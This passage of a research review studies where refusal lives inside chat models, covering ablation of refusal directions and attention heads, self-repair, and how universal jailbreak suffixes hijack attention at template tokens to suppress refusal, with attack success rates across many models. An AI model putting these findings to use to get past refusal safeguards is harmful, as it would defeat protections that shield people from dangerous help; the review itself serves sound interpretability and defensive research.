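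The other kind of ablation shrinks a head's output almost to zero. Doing this to as many as five heads raised the success rate by at most 3 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that heads matter for extracting information about harm, and suggest that redundancy hides the effect of shrinking their outputs. But a flattened head still writes to the residual stream, adding roughly an average over the whole prompt. This output may interfere with later layers. If so, the 60-point rise shows that flattening one head can disrupt refusal, but not that refusal depends on that head.

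Silencing heads worked 3 to 45 points better when the team chose the heads separately for each request. This would happen if refusal were distributed and different requests relied on different heads. But choosing from 1,024 heads for every request also gives the search many more chances to find one that happens to change the model's decision.

Later tests of single attention heads have mostly found small effects. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that silencing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen 2.5 1.5B left the refusal rate at 100%, as did removing all the attention in a middle layer. Removing attention from the first layer seemed to eliminate refusal, but the replies were gibberish. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* describes a gentler test that replaced one head's output on a refused prompt with its output on an answered one. The most effective heads reversed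 3 of 49 mistaken refusals, and none of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests.

### When other parts compensate

A head whose removal changes nothing may still contribute to refusal, because other parts of the model can compensate, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When they disrupted an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the model's preferred answer had lost.

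Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was partial and varied greatly from one token to the next. Possibly 30% of it came from a step that rescales the residual stream before the model chooses a token. Removing a head usually reduces the stream's magnitude, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains.

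It would be natural to picture a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They asked four models to judge statements true or false and gradually varied the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict. The contribution of a later component r was roughly

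E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 when the main signal is intact, 0 when it is gone, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer. The term "own" is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the main signal. If γ is negative, r is a *counterweight*, which pushes against the main signal in proportion to its strength. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

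Suppose the main component adds 10 to the score for refusing and a second component, which responds to the first, subtracts 4, for a total of 6. Removing the main component also stops the second from subtracting, so the total falls to 0. The score has dropped by 6 instead of 10, so it looks as if the model repaired 4 points of damage, even though no new component became active.

A true backup would make refusal redundant, whereas a counterweight would only make the main component look less important than it is. Researchers could tell the two apart by removing the main component gradually, because a backup should start to contribute at some threshold, while a counterweight changes steadily. None of these three studies tested refusal. Young mentions self-repair as a possible reason why some newer models keep refusing after direction-based removal, but didn't test it.

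### Finding a behavior and changing it

Knowing where a model carries information may not be enough to decide where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored the original activations over a few neighboring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. They then edited the weights of one layer to make the model output a false answer instead.

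The edits worked well at almost every layer, including layers where the location test had found little sign of the fact. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location test's results raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that has built up at others.

The same caution applies to refusal. Ablating a direction at layer 12 shows that refusal can be controlled there, and transplanting layers 8 to 11 shows that safety training left something useful in them. Neither result establishes which layers determine whether an unmodified model refuses, so the two needn't identify the same layers. The table groups the results by the sense of localization each one provides evidence about.

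| Result | Sense | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one direction per layer ended nearly all refusals in Llama 3.1 8B | Dimensions | Localized |
| Wei and colleagues removed under 2.5% of ranks | Dimensions | Localized |
| Leaving out layer 12 made no difference to ablation | Components | Redundant across layers |
| *Localizing Safety Alignment*: MLPs carried over most refusals | Components | Concentrated in MLPs, but spread over depth |
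| Wei and colleagues pruned under 3% of weights | Components | Sparse, but millions of weights |
| Karamat and Chamon pruned 0.19% of weights | Components | Partly localized in matrices that write to the residual stream |
| *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*: ablating 0.1% of MLP activations cut refusals | Components | Localized, to a degree that varies by model |
| Zhou and colleagues flattened one head's attention | Components | One head can disrupt refusal |
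| *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*: silencing any single head changed nothing | Components | No single head is necessary |
| *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*: replacing one head's output rarely reversed a refusal | Components | Distributed or redundant |
| *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*: a change at the start of the assistant's turn restored refusal in one scenario | Token positions | Localized for some prompts |

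## What do universal suffixes do inside the model?

A suffix comes after the request, and attention carries information only forward. The suffix therefore can't change activations at the request's tokens, including any that indicate the request is harmful. It can affect only activations at its own tokens and at the template and reply tokens that follow. If one suffix stops a model from refusing hundreds of requests, it must do so at those positions.

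### One suffix on a small model

Arditi and colleagues looked for the effect in Qwen 1.8B with one suffix that worked on many requests. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one three times: alone, with the suffix, and with a fresh random string of the same length. Each time, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its reply.

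The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with random strings, so adding gibberish alone doesn't lower it. With the suffix, it fell to about the level for 128 harmless requests.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible. Each head adds a vector to the residual stream, and the part of that vector along the refusal direction is the head's direct contribution to refusal. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. The suffix sharply reduced these heads' contributions. The heads normally attend from the last template token to the request, but much of their attention shifted to the suffix when it was present, and random strings had much less effect.

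A suffix can do this because each head has a fixed amount of attention to divide. The head gives every earlier token a score s, and the share of attention that token j receives is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose the exponentials of the attention scores add up to 8 for the request's tokens and 2 for all other tokens, so the request gets 80% of the head's attention. If a suffix adds 30, the total rises to 40 and the request's share falls to 20%, although the request's scores haven't changed.

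Arditi and colleagues point out that their experiment covered one model and one suffix. It was also observational, since they saw attention move and the refusal signal fall but didn't move the attention back to test whether the model would refuse again.

### Blocking the route from suffix to reply

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif ran that kind of test on a much larger collection. Their 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B ranged from almost useless to successful on about 60% of requests. All of them came from the same search on the same model, so the team could look for what the strong ones did differently.

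The first experiment used *attention knockout*, which prevents tokens in one part of the prompt from attending to tokens in another and leaves all other attention in place. The attack stopped working when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last template token. If no template token can attend to the suffix at any layer, that computation runs almost as if the suffix weren't there, and the reply will start with a refusal. The more informative finding is that the attack still failed even though later words of the reply could attend to the suffix directly. The suffix evidently takes effect before the reply begins, which is why Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow.

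Knockout tests whether a route is necessary, so the team used *patching*, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, to test whether it is also sufficient. If the suffix acts through the template tokens, copying its contribution to those tokens from a successful attack into a run that would otherwise end in refusal should reproduce the attack's effect. The results supported this, and the team concluded that the flow of information from the suffix to the last template tokens drives the attack.

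Knockout is less effective against some other jailbreaks. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested it on an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Blocking the rest of the reply from attending to those words in the early layers raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when the researchers blocked a similar amount of attention elsewhere. The early-layer attention clearly helped the attack, but most of the attack's effect remained without it.

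### Do stronger suffixes take over more of the attention?

The amount of attention a token receives is a poor measure of its influence, because a head can attend closely to a token and copy very little from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each part of the prompt adds. In a given layer, the attention heads together add a vector y at the last template token. This vector is a sum of contributions from the request, the suffix and the template. The *dominance* of the suffix compares its contribution, y_S, with the whole. Scaled so that all the contributions add up to 1, it is

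D(S) = (y_S · y) / (y · y)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and the template contributes nothing. The total is (4, 0), so the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 75%, and the request has 25%. The measure depends on direction as well as size, so contributions that cancel each other don't count as influence.

Successful suffixes had unusually high dominance for text in that position, which the team calls *hijacking*. More universal suffixes also tended to hijack more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 of the model's 26.

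A correlation of 0.55 is fairly strong, but it means that differences in hijacking account for only about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Even that figure may be a little high, because the team deliberately sampled suffixes with a wide range of scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than random sampling does. Two suffixes can hijack the last template token to the same extent and still differ in what they write there.

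The best evidence that hijacking causes the attacks to succeed is that weakening it makes most of them fail. When Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled down the strongest 1% of attention contributions as the model ran, the attack success rate fell from about 60% to between 9% and 24%. The model's scores on tests of general ability fell by about 2 points or less.

The small drop in performance suggests that the model seldom needs such strong contributions for ordinary text. It also makes it unlikely that the damping stopped attacks just by making the model worse at everything. But at least 15% of the successful attacks still worked, so either the damping was too weak for some suffixes or those suffixes prevented refusal in another way.

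*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports a similar result across several models and methods of generating suffixes. An *attention sink* is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. Punctuation marks and the marker at the start of a text often become sinks. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too, and reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%. Sinks form in transformers generally and aren't specific to harmful text, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a universal suffix specifically targets the refusal mechanism.

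### Does the suffix hide the request or push against refusal?

Once a suffix has captured the attention of the relevant heads, it could prevent refusal in two ways. It might *dilute* the signal, so that the heads receive less information from the request and write less along the refusal direction. Or it might *oppose* the signal by adding content that points in the opposite direction.

Suppose the heads normally write 10 units along the refusal direction in response to a harmful request. A suffix could reduce this to 2 units either by taking 80% of their attention and contributing nothing along that direction, or by taking no attention from the request and adding −8. The activation at the last template token has the same component along the refusal direction in both cases, so the measurement on Qwen 1.8B can't distinguish them.

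The damping experiment can help distinguish dilution from opposition. Scaling down a suffix token's contribution weakens what the token adds but doesn't return the attention it took from the request. If suffixes only diluted the request's signal, that signal would stay at 2 units under damping and the attack should keep working. If they only opposed it, damping would restore most of the missing 8 units. Damping stopped most of the attacks, so the content that suffixes add probably matters. This isn't conclusive, because transformers rescale activations between steps, and a weak signal from the request can grow when the rest of the activation shrinks.

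The work on attention sinks similarly found that suffix sinks change activations along the refusal direction, and that these changes accumulate across layers until the residual stream is much less aligned with that direction.

Zhou's team found that flattening one head's attention disrupted refusal in Llama 2 7B far more than silencing several heads did, which would also fit opposition. Like flattening, a suffix misdirects heads without silencing them, though the analogy is loose because flattening spreads a head's attention evenly and a suffix concentrates it. Still, a model could keep refusing with several heads silenced and be vulnerable to a suffix that makes those same heads produce the wrong output.

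### What predicts success across a million pairs

Ball and colleagues studied the same question statistically. For each of four models, they tried 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests each suffix wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A judge model labeled the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of them agreed with its labels 98.65% of the time.

Suffixes often worked on new requests in Qwen 2.5 3B but seldom did in Llama 3.2 1B, with Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B in between. In a separate batch of 2,000 suffixes for Llama 3.2, the average suffix worked on 1.4% of the 20 requests that the model refused without a suffix.

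The team used three measurements to explain which pairs succeeded. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ the activation after the suffix is added.

*Refusal connectivity* is a · v, which measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before any attack.

*Suffix push* is a · v − a′ · v, the amount by which the suffix reduces that activation.

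*Orthogonal shift* is the length of the change from a to a′ after removing the part along v. It measures sideways movement.

In the earlier example, the refusal direction v was 10 units long, and the suffix shifted the activation 8 units against it and 6 units sideways. The suffix push is 8 × 10 = 80, because the formula uses v at its full length, and the orthogonal shift is 6. The choice of units doesn't affect the results, because the team rescaled each measurement by its standard deviation.

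They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the log-odds that a suffix works on a request. Raising a measurement by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β, where β is that measurement's coefficient. The regression also adjusted for each request and each suffix, because some requests are easy targets for nearly every suffix, and the 990,000 pairs share 100 requests, so they aren't independent observations.

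| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measurements | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variation explained with the adjustments for requests and suffixes | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

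All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity in Llama 3.2. The percentages refer to variation in the log-odds, and those in the first row also reflect small interactions between the measurements.

Suffix push was the most important measurement in every model except Vicuna. A one-standard-deviation increase in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen and 37 in Llama 2, but only about 3 in Llama 3.2. For an otherwise typical pair, the same increase raises the predicted chance of success from 3% to 39% in Qwen, and from 0.14% to 0.41% in Llama 3.2.

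Ball and colleagues extended the case study of Qwen 1.8B to four more models and thousands of suffixes. They also compared each model's three most successful suffixes with its three least successful. The best ones greatly reduced the similarity between harmful requests and the refusal direction, while the worst ones barely changed it.

When tested alone, refusal connectivity had a clear effect only in Vicuna. Once the regression also included suffix push, it had a clear negative effect in Qwen and Llama 2 as well. We would expect this if success depends on where the activation ends up, because the same push is then more likely to work on a request that starts lower along the refusal direction. For example, suppose a model complies whenever its reading along that direction falls below 3, and two requests start at 10 and 6. A suffix that subtracts 5 from both leaves readings of 5 and 1, so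 only the second attack works.

Now suppose a suffix takes over the heads so completely that both readings end up at 2. The push is 8 for one request and 4 for the other, both attacks work, and the starting point alone doesn't predict success. Suffixes that replace the request's signal, instead of subtracting a fixed amount from it, would produce much the same pattern as the regressions show. The regressions don't prove that this happens, and with only 100 requests per model, they might miss a modest effect of the starting point.

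Vicuna is a special case because it answers some of the harmful requests without any suffix, and the regression counts those answers as successes. Vicuna's large coefficient for refusal connectivity may therefore partly reflect which requests it would have refused without a suffix.

In image classifiers, movement at right angles to the most direct route can carry an input across a curved boundary. The results for orthogonal shift help show whether such sideways movement also matters in chat models. Considered alone, more sideways movement was associated with more successful attacks in all four models. But suffixes that push hard also tend to move activations sideways, and among suffixes with the same push, the effect shrank to 0.29 in Qwen and became negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. In those three models, sideways movement looks mostly like a by-product of using real tokens. In Llama 3.2,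 by contrast, the coefficient for sideways movement is still half as large as the coefficient for push.

Llama 3.2 is also the model where the three measurements explain the least variation, at 19%. Adjustments for individual requests and suffixes explain a further 47%, compared with 15% in Qwen. So some suffixes for Llama 3.2 work consistently better than others, and some requests are consistently easier, for reasons that have little to do with a single refusal direction. Successful attacks on this model were rare, which makes any pattern harder to see, and it is the smallest of the four. But we might also expect this result if its refusals used several directions, or if the team's direction, taken from a single layer, captured the mechanism poorly. Four models are too few to choose between these explanations.

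### Does it matter what the request is about?

If a model had separate detectors for separate topics, a suffix made for a malware request should work better on other malware requests than on fraud requests. Ball and colleagues tested something close to this by measuring how similar a suffix's original request was to the request they tried it on.

They measured similarity both with the target model's activations and with a separate program that compares the meanings of sentences. Similarity made success more likely in all four models, but it explained at most 5% of the variation. Similarity measured with the separate program, which is the better measure of topic, explained less than 1%. The model's activations also reflect how harmful a request seems, which may be why similarity measured with them explained somewhat more.

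A suffix made for one request isn't tied to that request's subject. This is evidence against the idea that each topic has its own complete path from recognition to refusal. It is weaker evidence than a test on a whole held-out category of harm would give, because requests about different dangers can still be worded similarly.

The statistics alone can't establish that suffix push causes success. Activation along the refusal direction is a good indicator of whether the model is about to refuse, so nearly any successful attack will lower it, whatever the attack did earlier in the network. Ball and colleagues ran one direct test on Qwen and Llama 3.2, using another model to reword requests while keeping their meaning. Suffixes worked less often on versions that lay further along the refusal direction, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. In other experiments,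 strengthening hijacking, attention sinks, suffix push or sideways movement made attacks more successful, at least up to a point, which is somewhat better evidence that these effects contribute to success.

### A bottleneck after the recognition of harm

These experiments support the idea that universal suffixes tend to work by the same mechanism in the models studied, dominating attention at the template tokens and lowering the activation along the refusal direction. This doesn't mean that the model detects harm at those tokens.

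Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's message and the last template token. At the end of the message, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the last template token, requests clustered by whether the model refused them, so harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to harmless ones.

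They also computed a direction from each position and steered the model along it. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show whether the two directions had different effects. After each harmless request, they therefore asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the direction from the end of the message changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering along the other, the refusal direction, generally left it at no. The model could therefore refuse a request it classified as harmless.

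In some jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak but the activation at the end of the message still looked like that of a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction, and they mention earlier work in which such suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged.

This is slightly at odds with evidence from Joad's team that the usual refusal direction is tied more to perceived harm than to refusal in general. Both could be true if the direction carries the result of the harm judgment toward the reply. It would then differ from the direction behind mistaken refusals, as Joad and colleagues found, and intervening on it would change the reply without changing the judgment.

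*HARC* (2026) hypothesizes that a model may still register harm while writing its reply, even after an attack has bypassed refusal in the prompt. The researchers computed separate harm and refusal directions from the reply's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two diverged most in the late layers, which would make it possible for an attack to suppress one and not the other. But the researchers tested other kinds of jailbreak, so we don't know whether the same holds for suffixes.

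The toy model of refusal shows why this matters for localization. Suppose a model has 16 detectors, one for each category of harm, all operating at the tokens of the request. The same few attention heads carry every detector's result to the last template token, where any positive result leads to refusal. A suffix that takes over those heads stops all 16 results from reaching that token, even though every detector still works.

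This model would appear to have a single detector, because one suffix would work on every category and every successful attack would reduce activation along the refusal direction. But its recognition of harm would actually be distributed, and only the path from recognition to refusal would be localized, at a few token positions and perhaps in a few heads.

The search method may also make this path look more important than it is. Ben-Tov's and Ball's teams found all their suffixes with the same kind of search, which rewards a suffix for making the reply open with agreement. Since the model computes that opening at the last template token, the search favors suffixes with a strong effect there. A search that rewarded harmful content later in the reply might find suffixes that work differently.

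The bottleneck is also less complete than the one in the toy model. Even the best of Ben-Tov's suffixes failed on about 40% of the requests. Some requests may produce a stronger signal that gets through despite the suffix, or a different set of heads may carry it. Researchers could check by measuring a strong suffix's dominance on each request where it fails. If dominance is low, the suffix didn't capture the usual heads. If it is high and the model still refuses, information about harm must be reaching the reply by another route.

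## Does refusal that is easy to ablate also fall to universal inputs?

If ablation and universal attacks both measure how narrow refusal is, their results should agree. A model that stops refusing when researchers remove one direction should also have universal suffixes that are fairly easy to find.

### Two tests of one model

Llama 3.1 8B gives very different results under ablation and suffix attacks. Removing one direction everywhere raised its compliance to 97% in the replication that also tested its layers separately. Ben-Tov and colleagues fitted 30 suffixes to the same model, each on a single request, and the average suffix worked on only 2.1% of other requests. Suffixes from the same search averaged 11.2% on Gemma 2 2B and 35.1% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

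The two rates come from different requests and judges. The ablation test used 100 requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance. Ben-Tov's team drew on 741 requests, including 221 from a collection designed to be hard, and counted a reply only if a classifier scored its harmful help at least 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if a stricter judge halved the ablation rate, it would still be more than 20 times the suffix rate.

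A more serious mismatch is that the 97% is for the best direction, while the 2.1% is for the average suffix. On Gemma, the average suffix worked on 11% of requests, but the best of the 1,200 in the larger collection worked on about 60%. The average measures how easy universal suffixes are to find, whereas the best score is closer to a test of whether one exists.

The averages also depend on the search. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search objective without using more computation, the average rose from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen. The first search had evidently missed much better suffixes, especially on Llama.

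Fitting one suffix to ten requests at once didn't reliably solve this. At least one of ten single-request suffixes beat the shared suffix in two of three runs on Llama 3.1, all three on Qwen, and none on Gemma.

Arditi and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen 1.8B, one of the 13 models in which they could control refusal with a single direction. They fitted each of 100 suffixes to a single request, and only one suffix worked on a wide range of requests. Easy ablation therefore doesn't guarantee that universal suffixes are easy to find.

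### Six models on the same requests

A fairer comparison uses the same requests and judge for every method. Arditi and colleagues made one using 159 HarmBench requests and the HarmBench classifier. They edited each model's weights so that no component could write along the refusal direction, which has the same effect as ablation, and compared the results with those of suffix attacks. The last column divides the universal suffix's success rate by that of suffixes optimized for each request.

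| Model | Ablation | Ablation, no system prompt | Universal suffix | Prompt-specific suffixes | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% | 0.92 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | – | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 20.0% | 34.5% | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 5.5% | 36.0% | 0.15 |

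With each model's default system prompt, the success rates of ablation and the universal suffix differed by at most 9 percentage points, although the rates ranged from 4% to 84%. The correlation between them is 0.999 across the five models with both figures. Five models from two families are a small sample, but the three Llama models also rank in the same order under both methods.

The ratios also appear to support the proposed measure. On Qwen, one suffix for all requests did nearly as well as a separate suffix for each, as we would expect if the model refuses them all through the same mechanism. On Llama 2 70B, the shared suffix did less than a sixth as well as separate ones. From these attack results alone, one would conclude that refusal is localized in Qwen and increasingly distributed in larger Llama 2 models.

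That conclusion depends on the universal search having found the best suffixes, which it didn't for the larger Llama models. Another suffix in the comparison, fitted to several models at once, succeeded on 15.2% of requests with Llama 2 70B, almost three times the rate of the suffix fitted to that model alone. On the 13B model, the multi-model suffix succeeded on 13.0% of requests, compared with 8.7% for the single-model suffix. Using the better suffix raises the ratios to 0.42 for the 70B model and 0.46 for the 13B model, so most of the apparent trend with size disappears.

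### What the system prompt changes

Without the system prompt, the success of ablation no longer matches that of universal suffixes. Ablation then succeeds on 61 to 80% of requests with the Llama 2 models, about as often as with Qwen. This suggests that a single direction controls most refusals in both families, and that the large difference between them appears only under the default prompts.

Llama 2's default prompt explicitly instructs the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The wording doesn't fully explain the difference. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama's prompt to the ablated Qwen models, success fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B model. They also tried 12 system prompts on each ablated 7B model. The success rate averaged 30% on Llama 2 (standard deviation 23 points) and 77%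 on Qwen (standard deviation 6 points). Llama 2 seems more sensitive to the content of the system prompt.

A strong response to the system prompt could lower both rates for Llama 2 even if ablation and suffixes work in unrelated ways. Ruling this out would require suffix results without the prompt, which the comparison doesn't include. The suffix from Zou's team reached 84% on Llama 2 7B under other test conditions, so the 20% in the table isn't a fixed property of the model.

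Text attacks can also succeed more often than ablating the direction. With the system prompt in place, suffixes tailored to each request succeeded on 36.0% of requests with Llama 2 70B, about eight times as often as ablation. These suffixes must have overcome something that removing the direction left intact.

### Stronger ablation and stronger attacks

Ablation also requires a search, because researchers have to choose which direction to remove. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) compared the usual single direction with sets of two to seven related directions, each representing a different region of the harmful activations. They chose the sets by testing combinations on separate requests. They also listed results for the standard suffix search and a later attack that combines a suffix with a fixed template, both of which optimize text for each request.

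| Model | One direction | Several directions | Suffix search | Template and suffix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 59.1% | 32.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 88.1% | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 91.8% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 93.7% | 40.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 96.0% | 38.4% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 93.7% |
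| Mistral 7B, trained to resist attacks | 5.0% | 25.8% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

These results don't include a universal suffix, but they show how misleading a failed search can be. On Gemma 2 9B, the standard suffix search succeeded on 5.0% of requests, less than the 7.2% that the model answered with no attack. Judged by that search alone, Gemma would look almost immune to text attacks, but the other text attack succeeded on 93.7% of requests.

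The stronger methods also agree better with each other than the weaker ones do. On seven of the eight models, the rate from ablating several directions was within 12 points of the rate from attacking with a template and suffix. Some of this agreement is a ceiling effect, since most of the rates are above 80%. Still, the agreement suggests that weak attacks and poorly chosen directions can create differences that have little to do with how a model organizes refusal.

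The single-direction figures may also be unreliable. Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi's team reported for Llama 2 7B, but got zero. Their rate for Llama 3 8B may be low because they took the direction from the last token, whereas Arditi's selection procedure had taken it from the fifth-to-last.

Piras and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen 7B gave harmful help on 43% of HarmBench requests, while the figure in Arditi's comparison is 7%. Because results for the same unmodified model differ this much between the two papers, small differences between ablation and attack rates from separate papers carry little information.

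### Can a suffix reproduce a steering vector?

The comparisons so far pair an edit to activations with a suffix that researchers found for another purpose. Akar (2026) linked the two directly in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. Akar added a steering vector at the template tokens, recorded the resulting activations, and then tried to find a suffix that produced the same activations at those tokens without any editing.

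Akar tried this with two behaviors, using one vector to steer the model away from refusal and another, as a control, to steer it toward answering in German. For each behavior, Akar fitted a universal suffix to about 20 prompts and tested it on new ones. The two refusal columns below show scores for the same replies, one from the HarmBench classifier and the other from a list of refusal phrases.

| Model | Answers in German | Harmful help | No refusal phrase |
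|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 32% | 64% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 36% | 82% |

Without a suffix, the models in the study gave harmful help on 5 to 14% of requests, so the refusal suffixes did have an effect. It was much weaker than that of the German suffixes, at least by the stricter judge. The gap between the two refusal columns shows how many replies avoided the usual refusal phrases without giving harmful help.

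Answering in German is an imperfect control because any capable chat model will do it when asked, so a suffix might reproduce the vector's effect by acting as an instruction. No equally ordinary instruction stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The difference between the two behaviors may therefore reflect what the models learned to do when asked, as well as how widely each behavior is spread inside them.

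Akar also fitted suffixes to four categories of harm and tested them on new requests from those categories and from four others. Across the three models, the suffixes succeeded on 27 of 60 requests in the categories used for fitting and 23 of 60 in the other four. With so few requests, the difference could easily be chance. If each category had its own safeguard, we would expect a much larger drop, so these categories probably share a weakness.

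### How much of the gap comes from text?

The refusal suffixes were unlikely to do much better than the vector they imitated. On Gemma, adding that vector directly at the template tokens produced harmful answers to 50% of 22 requests, while the other vector produced German answers to 90% of 30 prompts. The refusal suffix reached 45% on the requests used to fit it and 32% on new ones, so most of its shortfall from 100% was already present when the vector was added directly.

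This suggests that the 97% from ablation is the wrong benchmark for a suffix. Ablation changes every layer and every token position, including the tokens of the request. Akar's vector changed four layers at the template tokens, which is much closer to what a suffix can affect. The 50% isn't a strict limit, because another vector might work better at the same positions and a suffix might work in a way that no single vector captures. Akar measured the 50% only on Gemma.

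Restricting suffixes to real tokens also makes them less effective. Akar compared how well ordinary suffixes and soft suffixes, whose vectors the search can adjust freely, made models answer in German. With a fairly weak steering vector as the target, ordinary suffixes produced German answers on 53% of prompts with Gemma, and soft suffixes did so on 97%. On Qwen3 1.7B, the rates were 80% and 93%. Replacing each soft vector with the nearest real token removed the effect completely.

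When the target was twice as strong, soft suffixes did worse than ordinary ones on Qwen (70% compared with 97%) because the model often produced empty replies. The extra freedom of soft suffixes helped the search match the activations, but matching them didn't always produce the behavior.

Akar didn't test soft suffixes on refusal, so we don't know how much of that gap they would close. Some evidence suggests that the search for ordinary refusal suffixes was also incomplete. When Akar doubled the number of search steps for prompt-specific suffixes, success rose from 41% to 55% on Qwen3 1.7B (three more requests out of 22) and from 27% to 32% on Gemma (one more out of 22).

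The refusal suffixes transferred poorly to other models. In the first set of experiments, the suffixes from Gemma 2 2B worked on 9% of requests to an older Gemma model of similar size and on none to Gemma 2 9B. The Llama 3.2 3B suffix worked on 5% of requests to the 1B version. The best of the five transfers, from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen 2.5 1.5B, worked on 32%. German suffixes worked 60 to 95% of the time in four of the five matching tests, but only 5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

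This is consistent with a shared mechanism within one model. Each model has its own activation space, so a refusal direction copied directly between those models might fail too.

For German, Akar also worked in reverse, deriving steering vectors from suffixes. The average change in activations caused by 30 suffixes worked as a steering vector on 80% of prompts, compared with 63% for vectors taken from each prompt's own suffix. The suffixes evidently shared a useful effect, and averaging removed some of what was peculiar to each. The same test on refusal would show whether successful refusal suffixes also share a direction that works when added by itself.

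### Activations that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces the activations created by steering. This is compatible with Akar's results, because Akar's suffixes only had to come close enough to those activations to change the model's behavior.

The proof starts from the fact that a model with a limited context window can receive only a finite number of prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves one of these points, and a prompt could produce the steered activation only if the point landed exactly on another.

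Mishra and colleagues show that such a coincidence has probability zero by treating the squared distance between a steered activation on one prompt and an ordinary activation on another as a function of the model's weights. This function is *analytic*, meaning it equals a power series around every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights that make the distance positive, so randomly chosen starting weights almost surely do too. They rely on earlier work to extend the result to trained models.

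The theorem sets no minimum distance between steered activations and the nearest ordinary ones, so they could be very close. Similarly, a random number between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than three decimal places, but it is always within 0.0005 of a number with only three. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close the activations are to future work. The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

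Their experiments on three small models suggest that the distance can be large in practice. A method that recovers a prompt from its ordinary activations one token at a time failed on steered activations at the first token, for every prompt they tried. Choosing the nearest token at each position mostly reconstructed the original request, which the model then refused as usual. This test allowed only prompts of the same length as the original, so it doesn't rule out a longer prompt that comes closer.

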